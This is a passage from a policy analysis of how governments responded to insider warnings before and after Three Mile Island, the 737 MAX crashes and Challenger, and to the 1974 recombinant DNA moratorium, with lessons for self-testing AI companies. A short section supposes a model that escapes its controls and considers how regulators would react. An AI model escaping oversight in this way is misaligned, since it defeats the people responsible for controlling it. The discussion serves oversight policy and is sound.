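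- If a cooling pipe burst, the escaping water could spin a pump's flywheel until it broke apart and threw heavy fragments.
- Duplicate safety systems were not far enough apart, so one event could disable both. At Unit 2 their cables ran through a single tunnel.

He also described how the NRC had accepted some of these faults. When he asked colleagues about the containment valves, they told him they knew the design did not meet the criteria, that other licensed plants had the same design, and that it was too late to require changes. In its published evaluation, the NRC stated that the design met the "intent" of the rules.

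The three General Electric engineers criticised the company's boiling water reactors. Their complaints included cracks in the feedwater spargers (perforated pipes that spread incoming water inside the reactor) and in the mechanism that moves the control rods, vibrating instruments, and the forces steam could exert on the containment in an accident.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear power for both chambers of Congress, heard all four men and their critics between 18 February and 4 March. The record, *Investigation of Charges Relating to Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the committee, had invited the engineers himself, although Ralph Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, described him as the Senate's leading booster of atomic power.

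General Electric admitted many of the defects but disputed how dangerous they were. Its engineers responded in detail on 25 March before the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC (*Working Group No. 4*, 1976). Ron Engel said the company had inspected 20 plants and found cracked spargers in six, but none had failed badly. He agreed that operators could not detect a crack while a plant was running, but said uneven power would reveal a large break. The company had tested control rod drives for up to six times their expected lifetime without a failure. His colleague Gail Ross said the industry's critics had "not come up with a single new issue".

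The NRC responded similarly, telling a New York congressman on 31 March that Pollard's points "are not new" and that a special task group had found that the agency had adequately considered each of them (NRC, 1976). But it had initially assigned the technical investigation to the director of Pollard's own office, whose decisions Pollard was attacking.

The advisory committee was more independent, and its answers reflected less well on the NRC. In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976), its chairman told Congress that most of the issues were familiar but six were new to the committee. NRC staff had already considered four of the six and dismissed them without telling the committee. One was the risk that new fuel in storage could start a chain reaction while workers were fighting a fire. Moeller added that some staff members liked to have a solution nearly ready before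 they reported a problem, which could delay their reports.

The committee also checked an account Pollard had cited, which said a subcommittee was "appalled" by Indian Point 2's electrical systems at a 1970 meeting. The committee did not find the word in its minutes. It confirmed that members had been dissatisfied with the design, and said the utility had later made changes that they accepted.

Pollard therefore had a good case that the NRC was bending its own rules, but he had told officials little they did not know. Agreeing with him would have required them to reverse decisions they had already made.

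### California's conditional ban

Proposition 15 went to a vote on 8 June 1976. According to the official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, the measure would have stopped new construction after a year, and cut existing plants to 60% of licensed power, unless operators accepted full liability for accidents. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut output by a further 10% a year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety and waste systems worked. Supporters called these conditions safeguards, while opponents called them a disguised ban.

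California voters rejected Proposition 15 by two to one, according to *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility with an obvious interest in the result, said in *California's Proposition 15* that the measure lost because voters found it too drastic. The campaign against it had stressed job losses and higher electricity costs. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

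But shortly before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown had signed three milder laws. One barred new plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Another set a similar condition for plants that needed their used fuel reprocessed. The third dealt with the option of building reactors underground. Plants already operating or well advanced were exempt. The federal government has still not opened a permanent disposal site for this waste, and the ban on new plants remains in force.

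Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by an allied campaign group, credits the initiative with producing the law. This is probably right, because legislators offered the bills as a moderate alternative to the initiative. The engineers' own contribution is harder to identify, because Proposition 15 was already on the ballot when they resigned, and an Assembly committee had begun hearings on it in 1975. At most, their resignations made the initiative look more likely to pass, which made the alternative more attractive to legislators. The engineers' technical complaints had also been about reactors, whereas the laws dealt mainly with waste, which was the public's concern. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) reports a survey of more than 1,000 adults in which opinions of nuclear power were most closely related to fears that waste would harm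 future generations.

The law's focus on waste also helped it survive in court. Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. A federal district court agreed in 1980, but an appeals court reversed that decision on the waste law, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in April 1983. The justices held that a state could refuse to approve reactors for economic reasons but could not ban them out of fear of radiation, so a law that relied on the engineers' warnings about reactor accidents would probably have failed. California argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become a costly burden, and the Court declined to look for a hidden motive.

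### What Washington did before Three Mile Island

Congress passed two relevant laws in the three years after the resignations. In December 1977 it required the NRC to write a plan to resolve outstanding reactor safety issues and to report on its progress each year. This law bound the regulator more directly than the companies. The engineers may have influenced the requirement, since the Joint Committee had questioned officials about such issues during the 1976 hearings.

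In November 1978 Congress barred nuclear employers from firing or otherwise punishing workers who reported safety problems, and told the Labor Department to investigate complaints. Legislators modelled the provision on ones already in the clean air and water laws, so they may well have added it even without the events of 1976. It would not have changed those events much, since nobody had fired the four men for speaking out. They had objected to how managers and regulators responded to known problems.

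The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had already received a much broader recommendation from its own staff. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, one of its safety experts, wrote *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972), a memo on a design that General Electric's reactors relied on. The design uses water to condense the steam released in an accident, which allows a smaller containment. Hanauer thought the disadvantages outweighed the benefits and recommended that the agency stop approving such designs after a transition period. Joseph Hendrie, a senior safety official, agreed with much of the argument but rejected the proposal because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power", according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS.

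### The five plants closed in March 1979

On March 13, 1979, the NRC, by then chaired by Hendrie, ordered five reactors to shut down: Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, two at Surry in Virginia, Maine Yankee, and FitzPatrick in New York. The NRC explained that the method used to design their safety-related pipes for earthquakes did not follow generally accepted engineering practice. The computer program used in the design could let some earthquake forces cancel out when it should have added them together.

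The blogger Devanney writes that engineers at Beaver Valley found the error, that the plant reported it, and that the calculated loads were only a third to a sixth of what they should have been. If that is right, the order came from an insider warning as clear as any in this history, although nobody resigned or spoke to the press. The NRC could check the engineers' finding by running the calculations again.

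Officials could act on the pipe error without admitting that they had knowingly approved a fault, because the error was new to the agency. It was not a clearer breach of the rules than the defects Pollard had described. He had pointed to written criteria that Indian Point did not meet, whereas the NRC later told Congress that when it first reviewed the five plants, there was no specific guidance on how to combine earthquake forces and industry practice varied.

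The remedy was also limited. Engineers had to repeat more than 200 computer analyses and strengthen pipe supports where necessary. The NRC lifted the order for Maine Yankee on 24 May, about ten weeks after it closed (Denton, 1979). Hendrie defended the closures to Representative John Dingell in June, arguing that the plants might not have been able to shut down safely in an earthquake (NRC, 1979).

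### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, fifteen days after the NRC closed the five plants, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators saw from their instruments that the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the reactor core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

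Something similar had happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor built by the same company, Babcock & Wilcox. A valve stuck open and operators stopped the emergency pumps too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the valve in time. Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had investigated the event, proposed new instructions for operators that November. A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly.

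Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the issue in two memos to James Taylor, the licensing manager, in February 1978. He warned that the same mistake at full power could probably have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Dunn recommended that operators turn off the high-pressure pumps only after the low-pressure pumps had been supplying more water than the high-pressure ones for about ten minutes, or after pressure and temperature had returned to normal. He called the problem "a very serious matter" that deserved prompt attention.

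The company's customer service staff were responsible for sending out the instructions Dunn had recommended, but they worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the system completely with water and strain the pipes. In August their manager asked another department to settle the question. He got no clear answer, and the instructions did not go out before the accident. The company was legally required to report serious defects to the NRC, but Taylor's department, which handled such reports, did not report this one. *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (Ward and Wilber, 1980) describes an NRC investigation of whether the company had broken this rule.

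Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had reached a similar conclusion by calculation. In 1977 he worked out that after a small leak the pressuriser could appear full while the reactor was losing water, which might mislead operators into stopping the pumps. His employer sent the analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, and the company took about nine months to reply. A member of the NRC's advisory committee had also obtained an early draft and raised it with the agency's staff. One of them wrote an internal note in January 1978, but the NRC did not alert the plants.

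James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had been worried about Davis-Besse for more than a year. When his superiors did not act, he took his concerns to two NRC commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

These warnings were technical, specific and largely correct, but none led the government to act (level 0). The 2026 warning by two OpenAI employees about monitoring failed in a similar way, because it stayed with people who had other priorities. However, at least two versions of the nuclear warning also reached the regulator.

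### What the Kemeny Commission found, and the pause

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The commission, which could compel testimony, questioned Kelly, Dunn and Taylor and put the Dunn memos into evidence. In its October 1979 report, it found that equipment failures had started the accident and that operators' mistakes had made it much worse. It blamed those mistakes on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Valves of this kind, it noted, had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants. It also concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

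In April, without waiting for the report, the NRC issued bulletins for plants built by Babcock & Wilcox. Their conditions for stopping the emergency pumps resembled those Dunn had proposed fourteen months earlier. The Harvard Crimson reported that month that the NRC was not considering closing any plants. But within weeks the utilities running Babcock & Wilcox's other reactors agreed to shut them down for changes, and the NRC made the agreements binding.

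The agency also stopped issuing operating licences for new plants until February 1980, when it allowed Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee to run at low power for testing. The NRC then imposed new requirements on existing plants for equipment, training and emergency procedures.

| Date | Government response | Level | Contribution of insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 1976 | NRC reviews of the four engineers' claims | 2 | Triggered by the resignations |
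| February to March 1976 | Joint Committee hearings | 1 | Triggered by the resignations |
| June 1976 | California's conditional ban on new plants | 6, for new plants only | Small; the initiative came first |
| December 1977 | Duty on the NRC to resolve and report on safety issues | 3 | Possible |
| November 1978 | Protection for nuclear whistleblowers | 3 | Unclear |
| March 1979 | Closure of five plants | 5 | Plant engineers reportedly found the error |
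| April 1979 | Kemeny Commission | 2 | None; the accident prompted it |
| April and May 1979 | Closure of other Babcock & Wilcox plants | 5 | None; the accident prompted it |
| 1979 to 1980 | Pause in operating licences | 6, temporary and for new plants only | None; the accident prompted it |
| From 1979 | New safety requirements | 4 | Dunn's advice, after the accident |

Both level 6 responses left existing plants running and cost the industry less than they would have a few years earlier, because utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors. Construction costs were rising, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident.

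## Why did warnings inside Boeing not stop the 737 MAX before two crashes?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground any airliner in the United States, much as the NRC can close a reactor. But while the NRC already knew about most of the defects Pollard described in 1976, the FAA knew much less about the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Years before the crashes, some Boeing employees had noticed the weakness behind both. They told colleagues and managers rather than the FAA, which had handed most of the checking to Boeing.

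### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

In delegated oversight, a regulator lets a company's own staff do part of the official inspection. The FAA has used this approach for more than 50 years. Under a programme that began in 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorises them to check designs against federal rules on its behalf. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA called these employees authorised representatives.

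There is a reasonable case for delegating some safety checks to manufacturers, because the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a modern airliner and the people who design a system usually understand it best. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical features for itself. On the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan", but many of its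 findings are based on Boeing's own emails and test records.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The rules also allowed the representatives to keep some important safety information inside the company.

Three unions representing FAA staff also warned in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX, that its Boeing office was concentrating on the company's certification needs and doing little oversight. They argued that later audits could not replace early checks by FAA engineers. The agency went ahead that July with the reorganisation they opposed.

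### What the software did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

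Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the new model without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA insisted on such training. The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

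On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

### Who warned whom

| Date | Concern | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic" | Boeing engineers | At least four authorised representatives knew; the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA |
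| February 2013 | An engineer asked for a system that could expose false airspeed readings | Boeing managers | They refused |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing colleagues | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | An authorised representative raised concerns about MCAS after a test flight | Boeing colleagues | They discounted the concerns |
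| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot described MCAS behaving erratically in a simulator | A fellow pilot | The FAA did not see the messages until October 2019 |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson warned about safety in the 737 factory | The head of the 737 programme | A meeting five weeks later |
| 2019, after the second crash | Curtis Ewbank complained that managers had rejected cockpit safety systems | Boeing's internal ethics process | Public in October 2019 |

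Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, emailed Scott Campbell, the programme's general manager, on 9 June 2018. He wrote that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He later testified that when he told Campbell the military would stop production over such problems, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board.

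Pierson was warning about the factory, but the main fault lay in the design of MCAS. Ethiopian investigators later blamed a manufacturing defect for the sensor failure in the second crash, but US investigators thought a bird strike was more likely. If Boeing had stopped the production line in 2018 to deal with Pierson's concerns, it would probably have resumed production with the same MCAS software.

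The concerns about MCAS itself were more useful, but they did not reach even the top of Boeing's own programme. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the 2016 redesign, told congressional staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled to respond to it.

Ewbank, an engineer who worked on cockpit systems, complained about decisions like the one in 2013. Managers had rejected a system that would have calculated airspeed from other instruments, allowing the aircraft to detect a faulty sensor. They objected to its cost and to the possibility that it would lead to simulator training. His complaint came too late to prevent either crash, but it helped explain them. In 2020 he wrote to a Senate committee that was considering reform.

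Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, told a colleague in 2016 that he had unknowingly misled regulators about MCAS. In 2017 he wrote that Boeing would not allow a simulator requirement, and boasted that talking airlines out of such training saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". He was not trying to warn anyone. Boeing gave the 2016 messages to prosecutors months before it gave them to the FAA.

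The messages became evidence in a criminal case. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a fraud conspiracy charge. A jury acquitted Forkner the following year, after his lawyers argued that he was describing a faulty simulator in the messages.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS, because the FAA had deleted a reference to it from the draft.

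In December, FAA staff estimated that the software, if not fixed, would cause 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years, assuming a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Those accidents would have killed more than 2,900 people. Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other airliners had predicted 10 fatal accidents or fewer. The public learned of the estimate at his committee's hearing a year later.

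The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later told the committee that officials had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The FAA's estimate also made a short delay look fairly safe. Most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet, and fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019. A rough calculation from the FAA's figures puts the chance of another crash within four or five months at one or two percent.

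The FAA's estimate of the crash risk was probably far too low, since the second crash came 132 days after the first. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow its directive and react within 10 seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken longer than 10 seconds in 2012, but the FAA apparently did not know.

Missing information only partly excuses the FAA. In December 2018 Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of the system. A draft dated 8 February questioned some assumptions but found no breach of the rules, so officials could still regard the aircraft as compliant after the first crash.

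### The grounding in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The airline grounded its remaining 737 MAX aircraft that day. China ordered its airlines to do the same on 11 March, and the European Union followed on 12 March. Canada acted on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States hours later. The day before, the FAA had said its data gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its position after satellite tracking and wreckage suggested that the two flights had crashed in similar ways.

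The regulators that grounded the 737 MAX first knew no more about MCAS than the FAA did. For most of them, two crashes of a new model within five months were reason enough to stop flights until someone explained the crashes. The FAA wanted evidence of a shared fault first, and Boeing held much of the information the FAA needed to find one. China may also have had political reasons, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States. China did not let the aircraft resume flying until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, more than two years after the FAA lifted its order in November 2020.

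### The reform of December 2020

About three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. In December 2020 it tightened oversight instead, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA has to review assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate checks on critical features. It also approves each authorised representative individually, and company supervisors face penalties for interfering with those representatives' work. The act also strengthened whistleblower protection for employees of aircraft manufacturers.

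The crashes triggered the Act, since Congress had been loosening certification oversight until they happened. But insiders and internal records influenced its contents. The disclosure duty addresses Boeing's silence about the redesign, and the penalties for interference address the pressure that representatives reported in 2016.

### The door plug and the warnings of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers in Renton had removed the panel, known as a door plug, during a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal. The blowout was much closer than MCAS to the kind of failure Pierson had feared.

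The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of this type for inspection, and that month it limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. It did not need an insider's warning to know that something was wrong. The episode also showed a limit of taking work back from Boeing. Since 2019, FAA inspectors had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, including this one, but a final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

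In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, testified before a Senate subcommittee about a different aircraft, the 787. He said workers had forced fuselage sections together, leaving gaps that could weaken the fuselage over time, and that managers had threatened him when he objected. Boeing replied that extensive tests had found no such weakening. Pierson and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, testified the same day. The FAA investigated Salehpour's claims but did not ground the 787 over them.

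The FAA received more than 100 whistleblower reports about Boeing in the first half of 2024, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023. Employees who had kept quiet probably now thought someone would listen, since conditions in Boeing's factories are unlikely to have become ten times worse in a few months. If so, the small number of reports in 2023 was a poor guide to those conditions.

Since then the FAA has gradually relaxed its restrictions. It raised the production limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that, as of late November, the company still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line.

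The FAA has also let Boeing issue final certificates again. From September 2025 the two issued them in alternate weeks, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued them all for the 737 MAX and 787. The FAA (2026) said it had found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. That is a fair test of the final inspection, but the door plug passed a final inspection by the FAA itself. The agency says its inspectors will spend more time earlier in manufacturing, where they would have a better chance of finding such a mistake.

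| Date | Government response | Level | Contribution of insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | None to the unions' warning | 0 | FAA staff unions gave the warning |
| November 2018 | Emergency directive to airlines | 4 | None; the first crash prompted it |
| March 2019 | Grounding of the 737 MAX | 5 | None; the second crash prompted it |
| From March 2019 | House investigation | 2 | Supplied testimony and records |
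| December 2020 | Certification reform | 3 and 4 | Influenced its contents |
| January 2024 | MAX 9 grounding and production limit | 5 | None; the door plug prompted them |
| April 2024 | Senate hearing | 1 | Triggered by Salehpour |
| 2024 | FAA investigation of the 787 claims | 2 | Triggered by Salehpour |

### What carries over to AI companies that test themselves

Frontier AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had. No US law requires them to get a certificate before training or releasing a model, and their safety staff have no official duty to represent the government. The FAA had the legal power to demand any record about MCAS, but it did not know which questions to ask. Giving officials the same power over AI companies would not help much unless those officials also had engineers able to examine a model, or direct contact with the staff who test it.

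A company can also change its product after the regulator has looked at it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and an AI company can keep training a model after safety staff have tested an earlier version. If new models faced stricter checks than updates, the company would also have a reason to call a new model an update. Both are reasons to copy the 2020 Act's duty to report later changes.

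Embedded evaluators avoid some of the pressure that Boeing's authorised representatives faced, because the AI company does not employ them. The company's own safety staff are in much the same position as the Boeing engineers who asked about the single sensor. They usually see a problem first, and the colleagues who judge whether it matters have a release date to meet.

The FAA's reasoning after the first crash could easily recur with AI. Officials had estimated an alarming long-term crash risk, but Boeing promised a fix within months, and they calculated that the risk until then was small. If a government learned that a model had escaped its controls once, it would probably hear a similar case for letting training continue during repairs. It would rely on the developer's tests to judge how likely a second escape was.

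## Do insider warnings ever move a government before a disaster?

Engineers described the faults behind Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes before those accidents happened, yet governments took their strongest action afterwards. Political scientists can explain this without assuming that officials were careless or corrupt, and their explanation allows for exceptions. In 1974 biologists persuaded the US government to write safety rules for a technique that had not harmed anyone, and in 2015 a former employee of Theranos, a blood-testing company, helped bring federal inspectors into its laboratory.

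### Why a disaster revives old warnings

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and in 1984 he published what became the multiple streams framework. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains his view that three streams run through politics at the same time and largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream covers elections, public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when someone joins all three during a "window of opportunity", a short period when officials are paying attention.

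An insider's warning usually adds only to the problem stream. Bert Dunn, the Babcock & Wilcox manager who foresaw the mistake made at Three Mile Island, had also written a remedy, but in 1978 no politician was thinking about reactor pumps. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. The solution therefore has to exist before the window opens, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

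Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, who has studied such events since the 1990s, reserves the term for sudden events with a definite time and place. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. An insider's warning usually lacks the last feature, because a manager or regulator hears it first, in private, and the company has time to prepare an answer.

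Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named the spill, while oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry testified more often and argued that the plant's backup systems had worked. It could argue this because the accident had caused no visible damage, whereas oil companies had to contend with pictures of oiled birds.

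Congress's response to a disaster depends heavily on what advocates have already prepared and what the law allows. Birkland (2019) notes in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that many provisions of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, had been on the political right's wish list for years. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, but Congress legislated on tougher penalties and school security, which were within its power. Birkland concludes that a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but cannot create a policy by itself.

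Several disasters close together have more effect than one. When Kingdon interviewed transport specialists, all their mentions of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and two aircraft collided over San Diego within about eight months of each other. Regulators' different reactions to the two 737 MAX crashes also suggest that one accident can look like a fluke.

Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. He has measured those effects over the two years after an event. The theory therefore explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, and it offers little help in judging which warnings deserved attention.

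### Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was made of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, found that gas had leaked past an inner ring. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas leaked past the inner ring in two joints. Later that year the engineers found that the inner ring in another type of joint had never sealed and that gas had damaged the backup ring.

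On 31 July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, which is reproduced in Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009). Boisjoly wrote that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying while it studied the joint. If the same failure occurred in a joint between segments, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the backup ring held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the problem, because the unofficial team had practically stopped functioning.

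NASA knew about the problem too, at least at some levels, and had imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the two most senior managers in the approval chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

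On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C) in Florida. Thiokol's engineers first telephoned NASA about the cold at 5:45 p.m. A NASA manager who heard them thought they were asking for a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were raising questions and decided not to tell the senior managers.

A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. It went as follows, according to the commission and Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, his own account:

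1. The engineers showed that the seals would be at about 29°F. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and those had leaked badly. They recommended not launching below 53°F.
2. NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.
3. Mulloy called the data inconclusive. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.
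4. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private. Jerry Mason, the general manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
5. Four executives, without the engineers, voted to launch. NASA accepted the new recommendation without asking questions.

The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers' evidence was less one-sided than it looks now. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, although the damage was worse in the cold. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, records the managers' defence that they had not thought the joints hazardous. They also had many other parts to worry about, since NASA had given hundreds of them the same top criticality rating as the joints. But Thiokol had commercial reasons to give way. It faced a $10 million penalty if its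 boosters delayed the launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*.

The warnings had influence only after the accident, and even then an engineer had to interrupt a hearing to raise them. On 6 February a NASA manager told the commission that Thiokol had recommended launching, without mentioning its engineers' objections. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy said everyone had concluded that the forecast temperatures were no problem. Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, stood up and said that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F. He and Boisjoly then testified, and the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* called their testimony some of the most important the commission heard.

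Thiokol demoted McDonald, but it relented after Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution in May 1986 threatening to bar the company from NASA contracts. It then promoted him to lead the redesign of the joints (LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*). Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him and he left the company, though in 1988 a leading scientific society gave him an award for his conduct.

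The engineers' warnings produced no response before the launch (level 0 on the response scale). The accident then triggered a presidential investigation (level 2) and a grounding of more than two and a half years (level 5, although the government was restricting its own vehicle). The engineers contributed by showing that managers had heard about the danger in advance, and NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the people who decide to launch.

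### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working towards putting DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. This was recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty biologists at a summer school in Sicily that year arguing about the hazards until midnight. Berg gave up the experiment.

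By 1973 researchers could join almost any two pieces of DNA with fairly simple methods. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy handed the job to a committee under Berg. The committee's open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry;
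- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

Scientists were also asked to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA, but most recombinant research could continue. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says everyone observed it, despite many protests.

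The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They replaced the blanket deferral with graded precautions, calling for stricter containment where the estimated risk was higher. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

The government acted because the scientists had asked it to. Their letter called on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this work, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The NIH created the committee in October 1974 and in June 1976 issued guidelines that required precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and prohibited some experiments. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants, so the guidelines count as level 4 for the laboratories the NIH funded. The letter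 clearly passes the trigger test, because no accident had occurred and few people outside biology had heard of the technique.

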